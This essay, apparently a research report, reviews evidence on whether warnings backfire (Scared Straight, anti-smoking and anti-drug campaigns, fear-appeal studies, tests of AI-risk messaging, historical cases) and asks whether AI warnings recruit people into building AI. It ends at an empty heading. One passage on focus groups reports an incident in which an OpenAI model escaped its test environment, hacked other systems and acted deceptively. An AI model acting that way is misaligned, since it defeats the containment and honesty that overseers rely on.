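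The odds of reoffending are the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who don't. Suppose 30 out of every 100 boys would reoffend without a visit. Their odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.72 gives 0.74, which corresponds to 42 boys out of 100 reoffending. On these figures, taking 100 boys to prison for the day would lead 12 more of them to reoffend. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 1.13 to 2.62, or from about 3 extra reoffenders to 23.

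The New Jersey trial had the most dramatic result but also the most serious flaw: three of the 11 agencies that sent children didn't assign them properly. Excluding that trial lowers the odds ratio to 1.47, which is still in the direction of harm. The reviewers also looked for unpublished trials and found several, so they are unlikely to have seen only the results striking enough to publish.

Nobody knows why the visits did harm, and the trials didn't measure anything that would settle it. Harsh treatment may have provoked defiance, but one of the worst results came from the 1967 Michigan trial, in which boys toured a reformatory without a presentation from inmates. The harm may also have come from introducing young offenders to each other, since they often went in groups of 15 or 20.

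In California, the visitors afterwards had better attitudes than the other boys on all eight measures, but the police arrested more of them. In Illinois, participants, parents and teachers unanimously supported a programme that seems to have done no good. If the researchers had only asked people for their opinions, they would have judged both programmes a success.

The most recent of these trials dates from 1992, and Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original documentary, says the programme is now very different. He may be right, but the later trials in the table were no more encouraging than the earlier ones, and the reviewers found no newer trial showing that the updated version works.

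### A tobacco company tells teenagers not to smoke

From 1998 to 2002, the cigarette maker Philip Morris ran a television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke", in which clean-cut teenagers explained why they had decided not to smoke. In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, launched a rival campaign called "truth". Its teenagers looked as though they might well smoke, and they talked about how cigarette companies marketed their products and obscured the damage to people's health.

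*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) used a survey of nearly 35,000 American school students, 16,327 of whom completed all three rounds between 2000 and 2002. Students who remembered seeing a lot of the "truth" campaign became more hostile to smoking, were less likely to plan to smoke and were less likely to start. Those who remembered seeing a lot of the "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but not significantly more likely to start.

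If "Think. Don't Smoke" did backfire, it is a strange example, because Philip Morris, which ran the campaign, made money from smokers. Davis and colleagues note that earlier researchers had accused the tobacco industry of choosing messages that would have as little effect as possible. The company may have wanted mainly to look responsible, and a dull campaign would have served that purpose well.

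The evaluators had interests too, since one of the four worked for the American Legacy Foundation, which ran "truth". *Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002), an earlier comparison of the campaigns, had three of the same authors, so the two studies are less independent than they look.

The students' memories are also weaker evidence than the researchers had hoped for. The survey began as an experiment that randomly assigned extra "truth" advertising to some communities. The extra advertising only modestly increased students' awareness of the campaign and made no significant difference to smoking. The researchers then compared students who remembered more of the advertising with those who remembered less. The experiment covered only seven communities, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Even so, the evidence in this survey that "truth" succeeded comes from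 students' memories, as does the evidence that "Think. Don't Smoke" failed.

Researchers can measure publicity directly instead of relying on people's memory of it. *The Effects of Tobacco Coverage in the Public Communication Environment* compared three years of daily tobacco coverage in six kinds of media with a survey of 11,847 young people. After weeks with more anti-tobacco coverage, fewer of them intended to smoke, and the effect was stronger among those who already smoked. The only hint of a boomerang effect was that young people's anti-tobacco beliefs were slightly weaker when anti-tobacco videos on YouTube had more views. The researchers treat this as an anomaly.

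### The anti-drug campaign tries again

The US government later replaced its anti-drug advertisements with "Above the Influence", a campaign that appealed to teenagers' ambitions and their wish to be independent. Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign* quotes an evaluation by Slater and colleagues, in which teenagers who had seen the new advertisements were less likely to start using marijuana.

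Slater and colleagues considered whether teenagers with more advantages might have noticed the advertisements more. They doubted it, partly because similar measures of memory had made the previous campaign look useless or harmful. If such teenagers tended to remember advertisements more, the previous campaign should have looked effective too. This is a fair point, and it also makes the previous campaign's bad results a bit more credible.

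*Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) used records of how much advertising ran in each of 210 media markets, so it did not rely on people's memory of the ads. Where more advertising ran, marijuana use was lower among girls of about 13 or 14, but not among boys of the same age or older students. The new campaign may therefore have helped some teenagers without doing the harm that the old one may have done.

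### Threatening people who pirate films

A warning that seems to do nothing on average might still affect two groups in opposite ways. In 2021, researchers at the University of Portsmouth asked 962 British adults how often they illegally watched television and films in a typical week. They then showed most of them one of three real anti-piracy messages, assigned at random, and asked how often they would do it in future.

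One message was a letter that a university sends to students caught pirating, which threatens to block their computers and mentions legal action. After reading it, women planned to pirate 52% less and men 18% more. Another message, from the charity Crimestoppers, warned that pirate streams spread viruses. After reading that one, women planned to pirate 23% less and men 31% more. Neither message had a significant effect when men and women were analyzed together. The men who planned to pirate more were mostly those who already approved of piracy.

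The researchers measured only what people said they would do, straight after reading a message. Kate Whitman's warning in the University of Portsmouth's *Digital piracy research reveals surprising gender differences* that such messages "might send piracy soaring" is therefore too strong. Men also planned to pirate more, by 16%, after reading the third message, a friendly appeal to support artists. That increase is nearly as large as the one after the threatening letter, so the threat may not explain much of the letter's effect.

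Telling people how others behave also seems less reliable for preventing piracy than for preventing drug use. Piracy Monitor's *Research* describes a later Portsmouth study that tried to correct people's ideas of how much others pirate, and quotes Whitman as saying that such approaches can backfire. One possible reason is that people who rarely pirate films may decide they are missing out.

### How often do campaigns backfire?

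People remember Scared Straight because it is surprising that frightening children about prison could lead them into crime. A leaflet that did nothing, or that modestly reduced smoking, is less memorable, so judging from famous examples exaggerates how often campaigns backfire. But few campaigns are evaluated well enough to detect harm, so some may have backfired without anybody noticing.

Later research has cast doubt on one famous backfire effect. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some American conservatives believed more firmly that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Many people came to think that correcting a false belief often strengthens it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and couldn't reliably produce the effect on any of them.

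Their experiments tested factual beliefs, so they don't contradict the prison trials, which measured crime. But they are a good reason to distrust a backfire that nobody has repeated, such as the one in the piracy experiment. Only the Scared Straight trials combine random assignment, several repetitions and a record of what people did.

### What carries over to AI

Even if warnings about AI weaken people's resolve as much as the anti-drug advertisements may have done, they should produce far fewer AI researchers than the advertisements produced marijuana users. A 15-year-old who becomes slightly more curious about marijuana can probably get some within days, but one who becomes slightly more curious about building AGI has to study mathematics for years and then get hired. A passing interest will usually fade long before that. The exceptions are people who can act at once, such as an investor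 with money to spend or a machine-learning graduate choosing between employers.

Scared Straight provides the best evidence that a warning can backfire, but it is a poor guide to AI. Nobody knows why the prison visits backfired. If it was because young offenders met each other, a student who reads *Superintelligence* alone would not be affected in the same way, but one who joins a club to discuss it might be. People who wanted to build AI have often met through warnings about it, as when Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

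"Think. Don't Smoke" is closer to AI companies' warnings. A company that warns about AI also needs to recruit talented people, so it would suffer if its warnings put them all off. Its leaders may be sincere, but they will probably prefer warnings that leave room for building AI carefully. Even if those warnings attract recruits, a campaigner's warnings may not.

The implied message that everyone is doing it probably carries over best to warnings about AI. People who give these warnings often mention that several rich companies are racing to build AGI and may succeed within a few years. A listener learns from this that many clever people have decided to work on it. A teenager who thinks marijuana is common may want to fit in, but an engineer who thinks AGI is inevitable can also use Altman's argument that staying out won't stop it, which can persuade people who don't care about fitting in.

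The impression that many others are doing it is harder to correct for AI than for marijuana. A campaign could truthfully tell American teenagers that most of them didn't use marijuana. But companies are racing to build AGI, and a campaigner who didn't mention the race would leave out much of the danger.

Campaigners could instead tell researchers how many of their colleagues are worried. Krueger kept his fears to himself when he arrived in Montreal, and if others did the same, researchers would have seemed less worried than they were. But the true figures might not help, because only 3% of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their main worry. Someone who heard that might feel better about joining a frontier company.

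Campaigners could also copy the "truth" campaign and attack AI companies' conduct instead of describing the dangers of AI. That might make the companies less attractive places to work, but it might also lead some people to start rival companies. Teenagers who came to despise Philip Morris didn't do this, but Musk and Amodei each helped to start an AI company after losing faith in another.

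## Do frightening messages put people off, and have warnings about AI been tested?

To learn what frightening messages normally do, we need ordinary experiments as well as famous failures like Scared Straight. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Researchers have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly ones meant to get people to stop smoking, use condoms or go for cancer screening. Warnings about AI are fear appeals too, but experiments on them are much newer.

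### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

By the early 1990s, researchers had plenty of experiments in which frightening people worked, and others in which it did nothing or backfired. Witte, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), proposed a theory to explain both, called the extended parallel process model. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, calls it the most frequently used theory of its kind today. It says that people who meet a frightening message go through these steps:

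1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad it is and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message and go no further.
2. If they feel threatened, they judge efficacy. They ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If efficacy seems high, they control the danger by acting.
4. If efficacy seems low, they control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the threat or dismiss whoever brought it up.

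A smoker who reads that cigarettes cause cancer and that a local clinic helps people quit may go to the clinic. Another smoker, who has failed to quit six times, may read the same leaflet and remember that his grandfather smoked until he was 90. The Communication Initiative says that an advertisement describing only the threat will probably work for non-smokers and fail for smokers. Non-smokers can easily stay safe by not starting.

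### What the pooled experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The studies compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening messages moved people in the intended direction, with an effect size of d = 0.29.

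Researchers calculate d by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals usually vary. With a d of 0.29, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if d were zero. So frightening messages usually put people off what they warn against, but only modestly.

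Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfire and found none. They tested two predictions about messages that frighten people without telling them what works. One was that these messages backfire, and the other was only that they work less well than messages that include this information. The results supported the second prediction.

Single experiments can show much larger effects. In 2000, Smalec and Klingle tested frightening messages about bulimia. One version said that getting help would be easy, because "all you have to do is talk to someone", and another said it would probably be difficult. The encouraging version had a d of 1.40, while the discouraging one backfired, with a d of −0.60. But each figure comes from only 22 people, and when researchers pool many such experiments, the average doesn't show the backfires.

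In 1974, Smart and Fejer tested frightening messages about drugs. Messages about marijuana made almost no difference to whether people intended to use it, but a message about a fictional drug put people off it very strongly (d = 1.66). This is the opposite of what we would expect if danger made unfamiliar things tempting. It is one old experiment with 194 people, but it suggests that a warning has more influence when people know nothing else about the subject, and that it can easily have the effect its author wanted.

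*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, rather than what they thought or intended. In the six experiments that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because a frightening message could improve people's attitudes whether or not it offers a way out, but change their behaviour only when it does. Peters and colleagues measured behaviour, which is what matters for a question about careers, but they had only six experiments. Researchers have done little to add to them. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour, and in that one the frightening material made no difference to how many people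 got a tetanus vaccine.

A newer meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separates the two kinds of efficacy. It pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and found an average d of 0.31. Messages that said the recommended action works had a d of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the action made no difference. Even messages that cast doubt on the action didn't backfire on average. Albarracín also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, and the new one reuses just over half of the earlier samples, so the agreement between 0.29 and 0.31 is weaker confirmation than it looks.

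The effect also varied a lot by subject: d was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment and society, based on 11 comparisons. A d of 0.06 means that about 52% of people who saw the frightening message would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The environment and society category is probably the closest to AI, because the threat is to everybody and one person can do little about it.

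Warnings about AI may also be less effective because many of the people who might go on to build frontier AI are young men. The samples in the newer meta-analysis were on average 74% female, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better on women. If the average effects apply to these men at all, a typical warning would make them slightly less keen on AI.

### What a gifted student might do

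Witte's model may nevertheless predict that a warning will recruit certain people. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has tested it.

Suppose a gifted mathematics student reads *Superintelligence* and believes it. The threat it describes is about as severe as a threat can be and would affect her too, so she looks for something that would reduce it.

A non-smoker who is afraid of lung cancer can protect himself by not smoking, but the student would be in nearly the same danger if she stayed out of AI, because other people would go on building it. Campaigning for a treaty may seem hopeless to her, and she may not know anyone who works in safety research. A leading company that says it builds AI carefully can offer her a job, clever colleagues and a plausible account of how her work would help. If joining that company is the only action that seems effective, then controlling the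 danger means applying for the job. The warning would have frightened her as its author intended, but led her into capabilities work.

Altman's May 2015 email to Musk fits this pattern. He thought that almost certainly nobody could stop AI, which is a judgment of low efficacy, and he proposed starting an organisation, which he did know how to do.

Most readers, unlike the student, can't join a leading AI company, so the model predicts that they will control their fear, perhaps by thinking about something else. Researchers who already work on AI can control theirs by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. So a warning might leave 999 people a little uneasy and lead one to join a frontier company, and none of these reactions would be strange.

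This argument's weak point is that it depends entirely on what the student thinks will work. If she believes in safety research or regulation, the same model predicts that she will go into one of those instead, as many people who read Bostrom did. Witte also had in mind messages that recommend an action, and a campaigner who wants AI stopped isn't recommending a job at an AI company. And if telling people they are capable makes as little difference as Bigsby and Albarracín found, her confidence in her own talent may matter less than the model implies.

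### Do warnings about AI make people more worried?

The largest tests of AI warnings are three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They published their plans in advance and recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about the catastrophe AI could cause, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

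Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI is already doing, as critics of the warnings often claim. People who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people in every group still thought the present harms were more likely.

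Hoes and Gilardi also asked the 3,000 participants in their second experiment how powerful AI seemed and how they felt about it. If warnings attract engineers by advertising AI's power, the catastrophe headlines should have made AI seem more powerful. The article doesn't report the results for either question, but the data are public, so someone could probably check quickly.

A master's student at Oxford tested longer messages on 1,200 Americans. Some read an article that described only the dangers of AI, some read a hopeful one about efforts to reduce them, some read a mixture, and a control group read no article. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the largest increase in support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development.

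All three articles increased support for regulation by similar amounts. The hopeful one did slightly better, though not significantly, and its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work. This is roughly what Witte's model predicts. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also a little more inclined to look for more information about AI risk and talk about it, so the articles seem to have made AI more salient. The student wrote all the articles and tested many outcomes without firm predictions, so some of the smaller results may be due to chance.

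The research group AI Impacts ran some much rougher polls, with about 570 Americans in total, and reported them in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similar, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

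In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. So the effect of a warning may depend a lot on what people read alongside it, and outside an experiment they usually read the other side too.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity but containing only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst at raising people's estimates. A reader suggested that this was because it included a 5% chance of extinction, which is lower than many people's first answer. These results make it hard to tell how much of the change in estimates was persuasion and how much was people clicking on slightly different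 numbers.

Other tests found what look like much larger effects. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, gave 100 Americans one of four short readings, and 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophe. But Wilson asked people directly whether the reading had changed their minds, which invites them to say yes. There was no control group, and the first 20 participants were friends and family. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a better test, which measured the concern of 1,794 people before and after they read a short story about AI harm. All the stories raised concern, and those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those about statistics.

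### Newcomers and experts

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

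The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Almost all of the increase came from people who hadn't already heard a great deal about the subject:

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
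| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing.) The drop among experts comes from two people, so it means very little. But the general pattern is clear, and since all the groups began with similar estimates, it isn't explained by experts starting out more worried.

This fits the idea that a warning matters most when someone first hears it. If warnings draw people into building AI, they probably do so then. But few people in the audience were choosing a career. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates and nine were postgraduates or postdocs, while 13 were retired. They had all come to hear a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and one of the paper's two authors gave the talk. Some people may also have raised their estimates out of politeness,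 although the survey was anonymous.

Warnings have less effect on people who already work on AI, as far as anyone can tell. The survey of 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also contained a small experiment. Each expert rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four passages at random and rated the statements again. The passages were:

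- an excerpt from Stuart Russell on why machines might not do what we want
- an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general
- a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- an ordinary *Wired* article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction, as a baseline.

The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and the passages' effects didn't clearly differ. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference.

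Some experts also explained what they disliked about their passage. One complained that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations were overtaking it. We don't know which passage this person had read or whether it changed their mind. Still, the complaint suggests that a reader can come away from an article about dangerous AI wanting to build it faster, and asking how worried they are wouldn't reveal this.

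### Which warnings do people say would move them?

Campaigners have mostly tested which messages would get the public to demand regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18. From each set, people picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

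Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but did a little better among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it came fourth. This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Losing a job is also a much more familiar worry than losing control of a superintelligence.

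Trippenbach and colleagues think one reason for the result is that people become defensive when reminded of death, an idea from a psychological theory called terror management theory. But about a third of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis had seen messages that mentioned death, and the researchers found no support for any of the three predictions of the theory that they tested. Existential risk may simply have seemed less real to people than unemployment.

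In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues say that people in AI safety were all "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and that such people are unusual. They may well be right, which is a serious problem for using these polls to study recruitment. The polls sample the general public, most of whom will never work on AI, while warnings would recruit from among these unusual people.

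Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, but doesn't say how many people took part.

In the first round, the script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, and participants found catastrophe much more plausible, with many horrified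 by what they heard.

Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that warnings from company heads are less persuasive than people tend to assume, at least among American conservatives. But the participants were judging whether to support safety rules, and an ambitious young engineer who hears Altman say that his product might end the world could easily react differently.

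### What the tests measured

| Test | People | Comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in the US and Britain | Random headlines or none | How capable AI is of various harms and benefits, how likely they are and how much they matter; in one experiment, AI's power and feelings about it |
| Oxford master's student | 1,200 Americans | Random article or none | Perceived risk, support for regulation and a pause, plans to read or talk about AI risk |
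| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | Before and after one of eleven arguments | Probability of catastrophe, how compelling the argument was |
| Wilson | 100 Americans | One of four readings, no control group | Whether people said they had become more concerned or keener on regulation |
| *Make it vivid* | 1,794 in the US, Britain and Australia | Before and after a story | Concern about AI risks, how vivid the story was |
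| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | Before and after, no control group | Probability of catastrophe, confidence, whether it should be a global priority |
| *Why do Experts Disagree* | 111 AI experts | Before and after a random reading | Agreement with nine statements about AI |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | 18 messages against each other | Which messages would most and least prompt action |
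| Engagious | Focus groups, number not given | Two scripts in successive rounds | Reactions to messages and policies |

None of these tests measured interest in an AI career or whether building AI had become more appealing. Hoes and Gilardi came closest with their question about power. The survey of experts included a question about when we should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", but it uses these to describe the experts and doesn't report whether the readings changed their answers.

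We therefore can't learn from these tests whether warnings recruit people, and the results could even mislead us, because greater concern counts as a success in most of them. For example, David Krueger, who became very concerned about AI in 2012 and joined a deep-learning group the next year, would have counted as a success in nearly all of these tests.

Looking only at averages could also mislead us, because a warning could lower average interest in building AI and still increase the number of people who go into it. Suppose that interest follows a bell curve, and that only people more than two standard deviations above the average go into the field. That is about 228 people in every 10,000. If a warning lowers everybody's interest by 0.06 standard deviations, the average effect that Bigsby and Albarracín found for messages about the environment and society, the number falls to 197. But if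 the warning also divides opinion, so that the spread of interest grows by a tenth, the number rises to about 305, a third more than without the warning.

### A trial that would measure attraction

Researchers could test this directly. They would recruit students in their last year or two of mathematics, physics or computing, because these students could soon be working on frontier AI. The invitation shouldn't mention AI. Each student would then read one of four articles, chosen at random:

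1. An article about a different technology, such as batteries.
2. An article which says that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful, with nothing about danger.
3. The same article with a warning that AI this powerful might kill everyone.
4. The same warning with a credible account of something else that the student could do about it, such as working for a government body that tests AI.

The second article helps separate the effect of AI's power from the effect of its danger. If the second and third articles attract equally many students, the students are responding to the power, and the danger adds nothing. If the third attracts more, the danger itself is attractive or makes the work seem urgent. The fourth article tests the inference from Witte's model. If students want to join AI companies because nothing else seems effective, fewer should want to when they are given an alternative.

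Immediately afterwards, the students would separately rate how powerful AI seems, how good it is for the world and how much they would like to build it. Researchers would also offer everyone a free half-hour call with one professional from a list of ten, including an engineer at a frontier AI company, a safety researcher, a regulator and several people who have nothing to do with AI. A call takes some of a student's time, so booking one is better evidence of interest than a rating. A few years later, with the students' permission, researchers would check where they work.

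The number of students needed depends on how small an effect the trial should detect. For two groups in which proportions p₁ and p₂ choose the call with the frontier engineer, the usual formula for the size of each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance. If 5% of students would choose the engineer without a warning and 7% with one, each group needs about 2,210 students, or roughly 9,000 across all four groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that, but from an online panel. To find 9,000 technical students, many universities would have to cooperate.

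Jobs are harder to study than calls because fewer people get them. If 2% of students would end up working in frontier AI without the warning, a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if the warning raised that share to at least about 3.4%.

Even a large trial couldn't rule out an effect on a handful of exceptional people. If the top 5% of students matter most, each group of 2,210 contains only about 110 of them, and a future founder like Sam Altman is probably not among them. Nearly all the students will also have heard warnings about AI already, so the trial would measure the effect of one more warning today, not the effect of a first warning on somebody in 2005.

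An ethics committee might object that the trial could cause the harm it is meant to measure. If a warning raised the proportion from 5% to 7%, about 44 extra students in each group that read it would talk to a frontier AI company. But most would only have a conversation, and they could read a similar warning in the news any day.

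## Have warnings drawn people into other dangerous fields?

Nobody has run that trial, but past warnings have reached people much more like AI's recruits than a teenager deciding about marijuana. They were physicists, biologists, ambitious students and, in one case, terrorists, with the skill or the determination to act on what they heard. These are individual cases, not experiments, so we have to judge for each one whether the people would have done the same without the warning.

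### The letter to Roosevelt

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and by 1939 he feared that Germany would use one to make a bomb. He first asked other physicists not to publish their results on uranium, but a French group published anyway. That summer, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, he and two fellow refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany could develop an atomic bomb and to urge him to consider a similar programme.

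In his letter to Roosevelt, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reprints, Einstein wrote that a single bomb exploded in a port "might very well destroy the whole port" and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over. He also asked Roosevelt to help find money for experiments. Szilard, who helped write the letter, got what he asked for, although people sometimes cite it as a warning that backfired.

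It is less clear that the letter caused the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Roosevelt read it in October 1939 and set up a committee that "slowly evolved" into the project, according to Letters of Note's *Einstein's one great mistake* (2009). The committee started with $6,000 for materials, and the work sped up only in 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

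But the British had started because of a similar warning. In 1940 two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memo which said that Germany might be developing an atomic bomb and that the best reply was to have one too. So Einstein's letter alone may have made little difference, but fear of a German bomb seems to have been a cause in both Britain and the United States. Einstein later said that had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*).

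Because the letter was private, it drew in scientists only indirectly, by persuading a government that then hired them. Many of them also feared Germany, but they had other reasons to come, including the war, their colleagues and the physics. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist to leave once it was clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb. John Wheeler, whose brother died fighting in Italy in 1944, regretted only that they had not built it sooner, and went on to work on the hydrogen bomb. If a warning about a careless rival brings someone to an AI company, we shouldn't expect them to leave when the rival becomes more careful.

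Nielsen also mentions a smaller case that fits the claim about AI better, because the person giving the warning didn't want anybody to act on it. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, worried that terrorists could make one. In a 1974 book by John McPhee, he hinted at a very simple way to build a bomb but refused to describe it. His comments prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. One was John Aristotle Phillips, then a student at Princeton.

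Phillips had no material to make a bomb with, and he later went into political software. So the warning drew a clever student to an appealing technical problem, but he didn't go on to work at a weapons laboratory. An AI student with the same curiosity would find it much easier to continue, because companies would pay for the equipment.

### Telling your enemies what frightens you

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, sent a colleague a message about chemical and biological weapons. In the message, later found on a captured computer, he wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*. He and his colleague started a programme the next month.

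This is unusually good evidence that a warning drew someone's attention to a danger. Al-Zawahiri wrote at the time, in private, and had no obvious reason to flatter his enemies. Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky, by contrast, was public and came long after the event.

But it shows much less about why al-Qaeda wanted such weapons. Harmouch (2026) describes the group's longstanding ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which bin Laden called a religious duty. American officials' fears probably helped al-Qaeda choose a weapon, but it would have kept looking for one even if the officials had kept quiet. This is the attention hazard in its original form, which fits AI less well.

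A ban can apparently have the same effect. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan learned that they thought such weapons were useful, and that this inspired its own programme. They give the episode only one sentence, so it is hard to know how much the ban mattered compared with Japan's other military ambitions. Still, it is a real example of people reading danger as a sign of strength, for which the cigarette and sweetener experiments gave only indirect evidence.

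### *Liar's Poker*

Most people who join AI companies are choosing a career, and the best-known example of a warning that backfired on people choosing careers is *Liar's Poker* (1989), Michael Lewis's book about working on Wall Street. Lewis joined the investment bank Salomon Brothers in 1985, when he was 24 and knew almost nothing about finance. He left three years later, much richer.

In *The End*, Lewis (2008) recalls hoping that a bright student at Ohio State University who really wanted to be an oceanographer would read his book *Liar's Poker* and turn down an offer from Morgan Stanley. Six months after it came out, he was "knee-deep in letters from students at Ohio State" asking whether he had any more secrets to share about Wall Street. They had read the book as "a how-to manual".

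Lewis may have embellished this story, since the letters conveniently came from the same university he used in his example. He was also writing 19 years later and doesn't say how many letters he received. More importantly, students who write to an author for tips about Wall Street probably wanted to work there before they opened the book. The letters show that the book failed to put these students off, but not that it recruited any of them.

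It is also unclear whether the book was much of a warning. Lewis says he "had no great agenda", though he might have admitted to this hope after a few drinks. Wang, in *Liar's Poker, by Michael Lewis*, doesn't believe Lewis wanted to deter anyone, because he makes Wall Street seem "far too glamourous". When the book came out, a reporter for the Los Angeles Times (1989) wrote that it made bond trading look like a cross between "Animal House" and "Greed Inc." *Animal House* is a film about a riotous student fraternity, so the comparison may have appealed to the very students Lewis hoped to save. People on Wall Street weren't much bothered by the book, and one Goldman Sachs trader read it the day it went on sale.

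Lewis also told his readers that a bank would pay someone with no qualifications hundreds of thousands of dollars. A student could accept everything he said about greed and still find this useful to know. Similarly, someone who warns that AI companies are reckless and mentions in passing what they pay may leave some listeners thinking mostly about the pay.

Finance would have grown anyway. Two people whose careers Lewis describes in the 2008 article entered the field by ordinary routes. Steve Eisman hated being a lawyer, and his parents, both brokers, got him a job. Meredith Whitney came from the history department at Brown University without knowing that banks employed researchers.

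### The Scully effect

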